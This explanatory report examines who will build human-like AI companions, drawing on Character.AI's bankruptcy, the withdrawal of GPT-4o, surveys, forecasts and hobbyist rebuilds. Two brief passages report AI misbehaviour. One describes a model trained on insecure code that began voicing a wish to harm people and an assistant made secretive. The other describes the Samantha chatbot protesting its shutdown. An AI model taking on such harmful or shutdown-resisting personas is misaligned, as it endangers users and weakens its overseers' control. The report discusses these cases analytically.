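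Bostrom offers this number as a judgment, without data. Still, wanting an artificial friend is much more common than wanting to destroy a city, and films and novels have made the idea of such a friend familiar to almost everyone. If one person in a million would destroy a city, probably at least as many would make an artificial friend.

Taken literally, though, the claim that somebody would choose every possible action is too strong. Grace points out that many machines go unbuilt because they have no value. Her examples include a machine that sprays excrement in your eyes, which she thinks nobody has ever built, and one that spreads caviar on roads. Millions of people have the skill to make either. The number of possible pointless machines is also unlimited, and there are only eight billion people, so most of these machines must go unbuilt. If *p* for one of them were one in ten trillion,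 the chance that anyone would build it would be less than 0.1%.

Grace's example of eating sand shows the difference between a rare motive and no motive. She observes that people worldwide eat very little sand because it is in almost nobody's interest. But a few people do eat it, some because they have pica, a disorder that makes people crave things that aren't food. The people who would destroy cities in Bostrom's example also have reasons, however terrible. Nobody seems to have a reason to spread caviar on roads, and having more people does not create one.

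Grace accepts that no serious theory of technological inevitability covers pointless machines. She mentions such machines because she thinks an AI that would ruin its makers is just as useless to them. A companion is different because its maker at least gets some company. But that is a claim about what people want, which *N* alone can't establish.

Research shows that people spread their effort very unevenly, even over things that are all worth doing. Clancy reports that in structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. So knowing how many biologists could study a protein would not help much in predicting whether any of them will.

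### What evidence of motive would look like

The argument for at least one builder needs evidence that some people want this kind of machine. The best evidence would be people who have already spent their own money and free time on cruder versions they had no prospect of selling. A user who rebuilt a companion after a company withdrew it would be especially good evidence, because that person still wanted the companion once the product was gone. Announced plans are weaker evidence unless the group behind them has money and skilled members. The builder must also want a lasting character, so a chatbot made as a joke for one afternoon is little evidence that anyone would maintain a companion for years.

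Individual cases are more useful here than surveys. Suppose researchers questioned 3,000 randomly chosen people who had the means to build a companion and found no one who would do it. They still could not safely rule out a builder. If *p* were 0.001, a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of missing every willing builder, yet a group of 10,000 such people would almost certainly include at least one. A single well-documented hobbyist, mourner or campaigner would show that *p* is above zero, at least for the kind of machine that person built.

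### One builder or ten million

Even if it were certain that someone would build human-like AI, there might be very few builders. With 10,000 parties and *p* at 0.001, the average number of builders is ten, and the chance of more than 20 is well under 1%. Unless many other people wanted copies, ten builders would mean about ten machines, enough to make the existence claim true but hardly enough to make human-like AI common.

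Bostrom similarly distinguishes disasters that a few people can cause from those that take many. A few people with very unusual values are enough if the means are widespread and one person can do great harm. Global warming is a problem only because so many people drive cars and cut down trees, and only incentives with wide appeal, such as money, status and convenience, can get that many people to act. Human-like machines would likewise become common only if they appealed to people with ordinary motives.

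Discouraging builders therefore affects the two claims very differently. If a new norm put off half the willing builders, *p* would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005. Among 10,000 parties, the chance of at least one builder would still be 99.3%, but the average number of builders would fall from ten to five.

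## Why companies make AI human-like, and how much they are expected to build

A single hobbyist could build a human-like machine, but only companies have brought artificial characters to millions of people. Some of these companies sell companionship. Many more sell general assistants, and give them a memory and a friendly manner because customers find such assistants more useful.

### The companion business

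Character.AI, whose users chat with AI versions of their favourite characters, was once worth $2.5 billion. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware despite its large audience. *Character.AI破产启示录*, by the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), reports more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform. Only about 139,000 of them, less than 0.7%, paid for a subscription. *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives a figure of about 12 million users when the company filed.

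PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) explains that a companion costs its maker money every time someone talks to it. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. That is only 35 to 58 cents a month for each of its 12 to 20 million users, but the company earned even less from them. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that monthly advertising sales had grown fivefold in 13 months to $2.5 million. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million a month at their peak. Even if both peaks had fallen in the same month, the company would have earned only 27 to 44 cents per user that month.

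Computing made up 45% of the company's costs. The company was losing about $8 million a month, slightly more than its average computing bill, so it would still have had a small loss even if computing had been free.

One company's failure is not enough evidence for the conclusion about the whole industry that Koebler (2026) draws in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and a Chinese rival has done better at getting people to pay. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched a companion app called Maoxiang in March 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, Maoxiang earned more than any other generative AI app on Chinese iPhones. That includes ByteDance's assistant Doubao, which has over 200 million daily users, while Maoxiang had between one and two million users in most months.

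Maoxiang charges users the way a mobile game does. They can subscribe for 25 yuan a month (about $3.50) or buy small amounts of a virtual currency called "cat food", and one user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. Sales on iPhones have passed $22 million, or roughly 35 to 70 cents per user per month, excluding Android sales and advertising. Character.AI's subscriptions never brought in more than about 23 cents per user. These figures are revenue, not profit, so ByteDance may still be losing money on the app.

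Replika has also attracted millions of users, but Shiller thinks nobody has yet sold a fully convincing virtual friend, because existing companions repeat themselves, lose track of the relationship and fall out of character.

Many people like talking to artificial characters, but few will pay much for it. This is a serious problem for a company, which needs its users' combined payments to cover its costs, but much less of one for a hobbyist, who pays for only one companion.

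### Why ordinary assistants have personalities

Most AI companies don't depend on selling companionship. Shiller observes that the leading ones could turn their chatbots into effective friends but don't seem to be trying. Their assistants acquire human-like features anyway because those features are useful. Suleyman argues, for example, that a reliable memory builds trust. He also points out that an agent is less useful when its user has to spell out each step, so developers want agents that can set their own intermediate goals.

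Personality can help a company keep its customers too. Shiller suggests that people might stay loyal to a service if it were the only one offering the particular assistant they had grown used to. People already use general assistants for companionship. Suleyman cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use.

In an August 2025 article, IBM claimed that more human-like interactions tend to keep people coming back, but it gave no figures. Users of the companion app Maoxiang average 14.8 minutes a day, more than users of the assistant Doubao, and Character.AI's average was five times as long. These figures may be only weak support for IBM's claim, because people open a companion app to chat and an assistant to get something done, and would probably spend different amounts of time on them whatever the personality.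 To isolate the effect of personality, a company would have to randomly assign customers to the same assistant with or without one, then compare how often they returned.

Even if personality increases use, more use doesn't always mean more profit. A subscriber who chats for twice as long pays the same fee but costs roughly twice as much to serve. Long conversations are worth encouraging only if the company sells advertising or charges for extras, as Character.AI and Maoxiang do, or if the conversations keep subscribers from leaving.

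### Reasons for companies to hold back

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal and regulatory trouble. It faced several lawsuits over minors in psychological crisis, some of which linked its chatbots to self-harm, and the US Federal Trade Commission investigated it. Film studios also pressed it over copyright. The company approached 28 potential buyers, but none would take over the whole business. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and hired its former chief executive and about 65 of its technical staff, but didn't want the platform.

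Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, thinks the bankruptcy would not have surprised people who had followed the company. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because the company was losing money on its users anyway and its founders had left for Google in 2024. But the lawsuits can only have made it less attractive to a buyer.

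A good memory is also a liability, because the more a companion remembers about someone, the more personal data another company can buy. The German article *Character AI* (2026) reports that the intimate chats of 21 million users were up for sale in December.

Shiller thinks public dislike could push companies towards blander products, which some people in the industry already favour. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, recommends designing systems to look like assistants instead of companions, and questions whether a chatbot should apologise or speak in the first person. IBM sells mainly to organisations such as banks and government agencies, which can train their staff to use a tool for a specific purpose, whereas a consumer chatbot reaches billions of people who have had no training.

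Much of the most valuable work can be done without a personality. Shiller gives virtual employees and virtual researchers a mindedness score of 0.36, less than half that of a virtual friend, since specialised programs may do such work just as well. Companies that sell artificial workers also have a reason to avoid making them look like slaves. If most of the money in AI comes from this kind of work, the industry could grow a great deal without producing many human-like machines.

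### Whether anyone has to intend it

Suleyman claims that seemingly conscious AI will appear only if someone engineers it. There are two objections to this claim. Rossi makes one in the IBM article, where she says that language, memory and empathy "can be embedded for reasons of usefulness" and that together they make a system that seems conscious.

Suppose one team at a company adds memory so that customers needn't repeat themselves, another adds planning so that the assistant can book a whole trip, and a third makes its tone warmer because customers complained that it was curt. Suleyman would be right that engineers had to put each part in, and Rossi would also be right that none of them set out to build something that seems like a person. They disagree only about whether anyone has to want the combination. Suleyman thinks somebody must package the parts so smoothly that they give the impression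 of a conscious being, but product teams try to make features work together smoothly whether or not they want to give that impression.

Usefulness explains some of Suleyman's ingredients better than others. A customer who wants help with a tax return has no use for an assistant that describes how their last conversation felt or has desires of its own. If such features appear in ordinary products, something other than usefulness must explain them.

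Researchers at Anthropic think AI assistants' human-like traits come from the training data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate characters because it has to predict text written by and about people. For example, to plausibly continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, a model has to work out what each of them knows and wants. In later training, developers select and refine one character, the helpful assistant, that users then talk to. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* states the conclusion strongly: "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like."

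The best evidence that AI models pick up human-like behaviour by imitating human writers is behaviour that does the developer no good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Another, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors". Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to do these things, but one would expect them from a program that imitates human writers.

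Marks and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model began to express a wish to harm people, but not when the requests in its training data asked for insecure code. On the persona account, writing insecure code unasked implies that the assistant is the sort of character who would sabotage someone's work, while writing it on request implies only that the assistant follows instructions. Other researchers found the internal patterns that a model uses to represent sarcasm or secrecy in human characters. When they activated those patterns, the assistant became sarcastic or secretive itself.

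This evidence makes it likely that a model trained on human writing will behave in human-like ways by default, but it doesn't show that a complete seemingly conscious AI will result. An assistant that mentions its ancestors in one answer and calls itself a computer program in the next has no stable sense of self. Anthropic also trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, so Claude isn't a clean test of how models behave by default. Marks and colleagues are unsure how long their account will remain accurate, because developers are doing more training after the text-prediction stage, which may make models less like human characters.

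If the account is right, building the AI Suleyman wants, with few "markers of consciousness", would take more work than he implies, because developers would have to remove human-like behaviour that the model had already learned, not just avoid adding it.

### The reaction to losing GPT-4o

OpenAI provided an unplanned test in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to the old model again. Rossi says some users reacted as if they had lost a friend, and recalls people saying that the model had helped them through difficult situations in their lives. (The IBM article calls it GPT-4.)

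OpenAI had offered GPT-4o as a general assistant, so the reaction shows that people can become attached to a machine much as they would to a person, even when it is sold for other purposes. That supports Rossi. But OpenAI had chosen to make the model friendly and conversational, so the attachment wasn't entirely accidental.

The episode doesn't refute Suleyman's narrower claim. GPT-4o had no lasting goals of its own and little autonomy, so it lacked several of his eight ingredients. People can also miss something without thinking it is conscious. Fans grieve when a television series ends, and some of GPT-4o's users may have missed its style or its usefulness.

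The protests are also weak evidence of how common such attachment was, because users who had lost a friend had more reason to complain than users who hadn't noticed the change. But even a small minority of ChatGPT's users would be a very large number of people. If useful assistants can produce this much attachment as a by-product, machines that some people treat as persons may spread even if no one sets out to build them.

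### What 67 experts expected

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about who would create digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. For these questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning and created by 2040, and then estimate shares of all the digital minds that would exist ten years after the first. Caviola and Saad told them to count only systems whose lives could go well or badly at least roughly as much as a typical human's.

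| Producer | Median share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 65% | 59.1% |
| Governments | 15% | 20.9% |
| Universities | 5% | 8.5% |
| Open-source developers | 5% | 6.0% |
| Others | 3% | 9.9% |

The means add up to 104%, so not every participant gave a complete set of shares totalling 100%. "Others" included nonprofits, religious groups and independent individuals. Their mean share is more than three times the median, which suggests that a few participants expected these groups to produce a lot.

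Participants favoured companies mainly because companies lead AI development now. Some pointed out that the list left out digital minds, which might create other digital minds. Others noted that when several organisations work on one system, it may be unclear which one produced it. The same problem arises when a hobbyist writes a character for a company's model.

Caviola and Saad also asked what share of digital minds people would design to interact with humans in a conversational, human-like way. The median answer was 10%. Most participants expected a small minority or none, but about a third expected a majority, which raised the mean to 30.9%. The median estimate of the share that people would create with the intention of making a digital mind was 37%, and the mean was 43.6%. These estimates clustered near zero, near 100% and, in a smaller group, around 50%, so very few participants expected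 a share near 37%.

The sample was not representative, because Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups and professional networks already interested in the subject. They warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important are probably overrepresented. Only two participants said they worked in industry, although companies were the expected producers.

A larger difficulty is that the survey concerned conscious systems, whereas human-like AI only has to seem like a person. The survey's definition would exclude a companion with millions of users if it felt nothing, but include a conscious system that designed microchips without talking to anyone. Some participants expected few digital minds to be sociable because an AI system might not need experiences to hold a conversation. If they are right, there could be billions of human-like companions even if only 10% of digital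 minds had a social function.

The 37% figure doesn't settle the dispute between Suleyman and Rossi either, because it concerns whether people will create consciousness on purpose. A company could deliberately design a system to seem conscious while being sure it wasn't, or create a conscious system without noticing.

### Shiller's estimates from demand and from computing supply

Shiller's projections fit human-like AI better because he counts systems by observable traits. He made two separate estimates, one based on expected demand and the other on expected computing power.

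To estimate demand, he considered more than a dozen uses, including friends, tutors, pets and employees. For each one he guessed when a good product would appear, how many people might want it, what fraction would buy it at once, how fast that fraction would grow and where it would stop. He entered these guesses as ranges and had a computer draw values from them many times. For robot pets, he assumed an even chance that nobody would ever develop a good one. If somebody did, it would appear around 2030, and its potential market would be about a tenth of the world's pet owners. One percent of them would buy it at first, sales would grow by 50% a year, and about 20% would eventually own one.

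The supply estimate takes fewer steps:

minds running at once = (world AI computing power × share used for digital minds) ÷ computing power per mind

In the moderate case for 2030, Shiller assumes 6.16 × 10²³ calculations a second worldwide, of which 0.01% goes to digital minds. He assumes each mind needs 1.4 × 10¹² calculations a second, enough to run Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. That gives 44 million minds. In the optimistic case, computing grows faster and 0.1% of it goes to digital minds.

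| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high end | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 62.6 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91.3 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

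The ranges are very wide. For 2030, the high end of the demand estimate is nearly 500 times the median. Shiller's summaries of the results also differ. He mentions hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050 in his abstract, but says in his executive summary that there could be that many by the early 2030s and billions by 2050.

The demand figures also include many systems that would hardly seem like persons. Of the 253 million digital minds in the median estimate for 2035, 204 million are "virtual guides", such as tutors, coaches and therapists. Shiller gives these a score of only 0.28, not far above that of a plain coding tool. Virtual friends account for just 6.6 million, fewer than the people who already use Character.AI, whose chatbots he considers too inconsistent to qualify. His median forecast therefore includes far fewer convincing companions than the total suggests. But the total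 leaves out any use that fails to take off in more than half of his simulations, because he adds up the medians for each use. Adding up the averages instead gives 2.5 billion for 2035.

The supply estimate depends heavily on how much computing a mind needs. If each one needed as much as Shiller's estimate for a human brain, the 44 million in 2030 would shrink to about 62,000. But the formula counts only minds running at the same moment. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, so 28 of them could share the hardware for one mind if users spread their conversations evenly through the week. Capacity for 44 million minds could then serve about 1.2 billion friends. Most people would probably want to chat in the evening, which would lower the number, but capacity would still far exceed the median demand for 2030.

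### Why consumer comfort may be the limit

Because of this gap, Shiller expects demand to run out before computing power does. Even a small share of the world's AI chips could run more digital minds than people are likely to want, and companies could build more chips if demand rose. People need only so many friends or tutors and have limited time to spend with them. It is uncertain how comfortable people will be with person-like machines. If people like them, companies may give a personality even to products that don't need one, such as household robots.

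Shiller thinks befriending an AI might become taboo, especially if people also lose their jobs to AI. But Shiller also thinks people who start with a kind of AI they find harmless could gradually get used to more person-like ones.

Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates this argument. Its users were comfortable enough with artificial characters to spend more than an hour a day with them, but they weren't necessarily willing to pay, and the company couldn't cover its computing bill even though chips were available. Shiller acknowledges that price affects demand, and computing is getting cheaper quickly, so this obstacle may shrink. For now, a forecast based on comfort alone would overestimate how many companions firms can afford to run.

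### Why market share doesn't show who builds first

Both works suggest that companies will make most human-like machines if these become common, but neither shows who will build the first. Caviola and Saad asked about the systems in existence ten years after the first one, so the median share of 65% for companies isn't the chance that a company will be first. Two bicycle makers built the first successful powered aeroplane, for example, but large manufacturers now build nearly all airliners.

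A small share could still be a large number of digital minds. The median participant expected 3% to come from nonprofits, religious groups, individuals and others, which would be 300,000 if there were ten million in total. Even one would show that someone outside companies, governments and universities had built a digital mind.

Shiller's demand model is also poorly suited to finding that one builder, because it counts products with customers. One of his categories is the "free agent", an AI system that pursues its own interests and has no assigned role. His median forecast for free agents is zero in every year up to 2050, because he sees no clear reason for anyone to sell them. But he writes that some people will probably want to build them "for a variety of idiosyncratic reasons."

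## Hobbyists, artists and mourners as builders

Plenty of people already build things that nobody would pay them to build. *Free Innovation* (von Hippel, 2017) describes consumers who develop products at their own expense, in their spare time, and do nothing to stop others from copying their designs. One was John Costik, a software engineer at an American supermarket chain, whose young son had diabetes. The boy wore a glucose monitor, but Costik couldn't see the readings from work, so he wrote software that sent them to the internet through an Android phone and a $4 cable. Other engineers with diabetic children joined in, and the Facebook group for their system, Nightscout, grew to more than 6,800 members.

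### Building for one's own use

Von Hippel and other researchers surveyed representative samples in six countries and asked whether people had developed or modified a product for themselves or their families in the past three years. The share who had done so ranged from 1.5% of adults in South Korea to 6.1% in the United Kingdom, and was 5.2% in the United States. That amounts to about 26 million people across the six countries, more than 90% of whom had made no effort to protect their designs. Sichel and von Hippel (2021) estimate that American households spent about half as much on this kind of development in 2017 as businesses spent on developing new consumer products.

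Most of these people made tools, sports equipment or things for the home. Software accounted for 11% of the Canadian projects, which would mean about 176,000 people, and 6% of the Finnish ones. The researchers excluded purely aesthetic changes, so they might not have counted someone who only gave a chatbot a new personality. On the other hand, they did the surveys before AI could write much of a hobbyist's code.

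Von Hippel and Carliss Baldwin worked out when a project is worthwhile for the person doing it:

*v* > *d* + *c* + *u* + *t*

Building is worthwhile only if the value the builder expects exceeds the combined costs of design, communication with other people, production, and property rights and sales. Someone who writes software alone for personal use has almost no production costs and none for communication, property rights or sales, though an AI companion also costs something to run. A company has all four costs and needs enough customers to cover them.

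This difference matters most for a companion modelled on one particular person. A dead man may have a few dozen friends, too few to interest a company, but one of them may want to talk to him again so much that they would spend months building the companion. Companies can still serve such people by offering tools for making characters, as the game company Valve gives players tools for modifying its games.

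The builders usually have mixed motives. In Finland, 408 people who had developed something divided their motivation among several rewards. The main reward was enjoyment and learning for 43%, using the result for 37%, helping others for 11%, and selling what they had made for only 9%.

Von Hippel expects people who build for themselves to enter new fields before companies do, because they don't have to wait for signs of a market. Kayakers developed all 50 of the important innovations in whitewater kayaking equipment between 1955 and 1973, and 87% of the 108 that had appeared by 2010. But an enthusiast can make a kayak from scratch, while people who make AI characters depend on those who make the models. Von Hippel's example of computers is a closer parallel, since a company designs the expensive processor and amateurs can write software to run on it.

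*Comparing business and household sector innovation in consumer products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2012), a British survey, found that only 17% of home-made products spread beyond their makers. Amateurs earn nothing when strangers adopt their designs, so they have little reason to promote them. User innovation is therefore a good reason to expect that someone will build a human-like machine at home, but not that such home-made machines will be common.

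### An android on a balcony

In 2016 Ricky Ma, a 42-year-old product and graphic designer, finished a life-sized female robot on the balcony of his home in Hong Kong. He had wanted to make one since watching cartoons about robots as a child. It took him a year and a half and more than $50,000, nearly fifty times what the average American in the surveys spent on materials for a project. NextShark's *Hong Kong Designer Builds a $50,000 Humanoid Robot* notes that he first had to learn electromechanics and programming. People asked him whether he was stupid, according to TechRadar's *Hong Kong man builds his own Scarlett Johansson in robot form*.

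Ma made about 70% of the body with a 3D printer and covered it in silicone skin. The robot, which he called Mark 1, could bow, turn its head and move its limbs, and motors moved its face. It looked a good deal like a person, but it could not hold a conversation. International Business Times' *Hong Kong Man Builds Life-Sized Humanoid Robot From Scratch* explains that it responded to a set of programmed commands spoken into a microphone.

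Ma said he would have no regrets if he realised his dream, which suggests he was building the robot for its own sake. But IBTimes UK reported that he was looking for an investor to buy the finished robot, so he seems to have fitted two of the Finnish groups. He would probably have built Mark 1 without a buyer, since he spent the money before he had one.

### Roman Mazurenko's messages

Eugenia Kuyda ran Luka, a San Francisco startup whose first product was a chatbot for booking restaurants. In November 2015 a car killed her closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, in Moscow. He rarely used social media, and his family had no grave to visit, so texts and photographs were nearly all that remained. As she reread the thousands of messages he had sent her, Kuyda thought of using them to make a bot that wrote like him.

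The Week's *Her best friend died. So she rebuilt him* describes how Kuyda rebuilt Mazurenko. Ten of his friends and relatives, including his parents, gave her more than 8,000 lines of text. Luka's engineers trained a neural network on over 30 million lines of Russian, then tuned it to use Mazurenko's own words whenever they could serve as a reply. They used TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that Google had released for free two weeks before Mazurenko died. The main cost was presumably the engineers' time, and Kuyda regarded the work as a personal favour.

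Only a small share of the bot's replies were things Mazurenko had written. When Kuyda asked it who its best friend was, it answered, "Don't show your insecurities." She thought this sounded like him, though it made little sense as an answer. Another friend, Sergey Fayfer, found the phrasing unmistakable even in short replies. Mazurenko's mother said that reading his thoughts on different subjects helped her get to know him better and gave her the illusion that he was there (quoted in Longreads, 2016). Four friends found the project disturbing and refused to talk to the bot.

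In May 2016 Kuyda let anyone with the Luka app talk to the bot. The logs users agreed to share were full of confessions and of things people had never had time to tell him. She concluded that the bot was there mainly to listen. That makes its success less surprising, because a listener can get by with short, vague replies, as ELIZA did in the 1960s.

Quartz reports that Luka wanted even people who had never met Mazurenko to be able to use the bot. The company later made Replika, so a private project led to a commercial product. But the project began inside a company that already had the staff and software, and a mourner without a startup couldn't have done the same in 2016.

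### Project December

By 2020 a mourner needed much less help to build a chatbot. Jason Rohrer, an American game designer, made one for fun during the pandemic, using borrowed access to OpenAI's GPT-3. He named it Samantha, after the AI in the film *Her*, and made it warm and very curious. He then opened a website, Project December, where visitors could talk to Samantha and other ready-made characters or write their own.

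Joshua Barbeau tried Samantha and was disappointed. He then used the site to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* recounts that she had died eight years earlier, at 23, of a rare liver disorder. Barbeau needed only a website that somebody else had made, without the engineers and purpose-built network that Kuyda had needed.

Rohrer also had an artistic purpose. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* treats the site as a creative work that emphasises how strange it is to talk to a machine, whereas most games are meant to make players forget the technology. Rohrer called the effect "spooky magic". Several years before Suleyman warned about seemingly conscious AI, Rohrer told DevNews that GPT-3 only completes text, but that his site turned this into a conversation with "what seems to be a conscious entity."

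OpenAI learned of the project in 2021 and told Rohrer to restrict it or shut it down. NDTV reports that the company also wanted him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused, and OpenAI withdrew his access to its models. According to Futurism, when Rohrer told Samantha the news, it replied, "Why are they doing this to me?" A program that continues text in character would produce such a line whether or not it felt anything. Still, Rohrer called OpenAI's email a death sentence for Samantha.

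Project December had also used GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI could not withdraw because it had published the parameters. But GPT-2 was much less convincing, so a hobbyist in 2021 had to either accept a poor model or risk losing access to a good one. The difference in quality between models with published parameters and those their owners can withdraw is now much smaller.

### Rebuilding GPT-4o

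GPT-4o's return after the protests of August 2025 was temporary. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to the company's help page, business and education customers could keep using it in custom chatbots until 3 April.

Newer models were better by most measures, but many users didn't regard them as replacements. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people saw GPT-4o as a unique individual, and one user compared being forced to switch models to meeting a new person. A user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that any model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and concluded that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace an older one for its users. Like the August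 protests, the posts show why these users care but not how common such attachment is.

The Cynical Nerd, an anonymous blogger, watched some users try to move their companions from one platform to another using "persona blueprints", with mixed results. A blueprint can record a companion's history and manner, but it doesn't include the tendencies of the original model.

One user had gone further and written an app that gave the persona a permanent memory. It kept recent conversation in a buffer and stored older memories in files that the AI edited. The user controlled this memory but not the model, and complained in *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the company had made continuity impossible "with the stroke of a pen".

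Developers could still pay to use versions of GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT, but not the one most people remembered. Wu notes that the API version matching the later ChatGPT model disappeared on 17 February 2026, and the newest dated version still available was from November 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the API altogether in January 2027.

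Campaigners have therefore begun to ask for the model itself. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how a supporter asked OpenAI in October to publish GPT-4o's parameters as an archive, without the training data or methods. He compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. If OpenAI agreed, campaigners would not need the company to run the model for them, and it could no longer take the model away.

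### Moving house in China

A larger withdrawal took place in China on 15 July 2026, when new rules on human-like AI services came into force. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed the feature that let users create their own characters. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to export their data. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend.

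虎嗅网 followed several people who tried to save their AI companions. One, whom it calls Yezi, had modelled hers on her former boyfriend, Jianwen. She paid to export 35,000 chat records, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories, and connected a model to another role-playing app. Within days she had a new Jianwen. She was happy to have him back, although he no longer seemed to have a life of his own and had lost his sense of time, so he couldn't tell her to go to bed.

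A graduate student, Xiaojing, had less luck. She had talked to a version of her favourite game character for 673 days, but another user had created it, and the platform would not let her transfer the conversations. She wrote out his personality and appearance for a different chatbot, but its replies were incoherent and she gave up. Her case suggests that although users can easily adopt a shared character, they will struggle to keep it unless they can access its instructions and their own records.

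Other users loaded their records into programs on their own computers, where no platform could delete the result. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a Peking University graduate student who leads a team working on emotion and computing, published his data-export tool. More than 200 people saved the instructions, and dozens reported reviving their companions. Like the parents behind Nightscout, Xue gave away something people urgently wanted and the company had not provided.

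Yezi rebuilt a companion that had been withdrawn, at her own expense, which is some of the best evidence so far that private people will build a lasting artificial character. However, she depended on another company's app. The people who moved to their own computers fit the argument better, although 虎嗅网 doesn't say how well their companions worked or how long they lasted.

### Curiosity

Grief and attachment explain why someone would rebuild a particular character, but a person could also want to make a human-like machine out of curiosity. In August 2025, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes disagreed with Suleyman's claim that nobody should build seemingly conscious AI. Downes (2025) wrote that if he could build one, he would want to, "if only to ask it what it feels like."

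He probably wouldn't learn much from the answer, for the same reason that Samantha's protest proved nothing. But that might not put a curious person off. Rohrer understood that GPT-3 only completed text and was still fascinated by it.

Downes's remark is one sentence on a blog, and many people say they would like to build something but never start. It still illustrates how little motive a builder may need, since he didn't mention loneliness, money or a cause. In the Finnish survey, enjoyment and learning formed the most common main motive, so this kind of curiosity may produce more builders than grief does, even if mourners work harder.

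Curiosity is a weaker reason than grief or attachment to maintain a human-like AI system. Someone who only wants to ask a machine a question can switch it off after hearing the answer. A mourner, or a user attached to a particular character, has a reason to keep that character going for years, and the stricter definitions of human-like AI require that kind of persistence.

### How lifelike the results were

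None of these machines had all eight of Suleyman's ingredients. Shiller's mindedness score gives a rough way to compare them. The marks below are estimates based on the published descriptions.

| Project | What the builder put in | Sum of five marks | Mindedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1, 2016 | Over $50,000 and 18 months | 5 | 0.11 |
| Roman bot, 2016 | About three months, with a startup's engineers | 6 | 0.16 |
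| Samantha, 2020 | Spare time and borrowed access to GPT-3 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Yezi's rebuilt Jianwen, 2026 | A few days and an export fee | 9 | 0.36 |

Mark 1 gets the lowest possible score because Shiller's traits don't include appearance. The Roman bot gains a mark for its distinctive personality, Samantha another for GPT-3's greater general ability, and the new Jianwen two more for memory and a much better model. All four score far below Shiller's ideal virtual friend, which gets 0.87, mainly because they had few goals of their own and little ability to act in the world.

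In these four cases, the builders who spent the least got the highest scores. The improvement came almost entirely from better language models, which companies had paid for.

The scores also don't reflect how much depends on the audience. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish how faithfully a system imitates someone from how completely it does so. The Roman bot faithfully imitated the way Mazurenko wrote text messages but left out nearly everything else about him. That was enough to be uncanny for friends who had mostly kept in touch with him by text, while a stranger would have seen a chatbot that changed the subject.

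### Hobbyists and companies

Von Hippel's pattern, in which users build first and companies follow, fits only some of these cases. The Roman bot came before Replika, and Project December let the public hold open-ended conversations with GPT-3 two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the people who rebuilt GPT-4o and Doubao characters were trying to recover something a company had first given them.

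The order matters because the argument is supposed to hold even without a market. Kuyda and Barbeau wanted to talk to someone who had died, and neither needed a product to give them the idea. But Yezi and Xiaojing might never have wanted an artificial companion enough to build one if an app hadn't introduced them to it, so in their cases companies supplied the motive as well as the model.

Ma looked for a buyer and Kuyda's project contributed to a business, a much higher rate of commercial interest than the 9% in Finland. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, since builders who want investors or customers have a reason to talk to reporters. PC Gamer noticed that some accounts involved in the search for a new home for AI partners linked to books and Patreon pages, while less public users were also distressed at the thought of losing theirs.

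If companies stopped offering AI companions, fewer people would discover that they wanted one. But people who already want one would still have their chat records, and some now know how to use those records to build a companion themselves.

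## Advocacy groups, researchers and religious groups as builders

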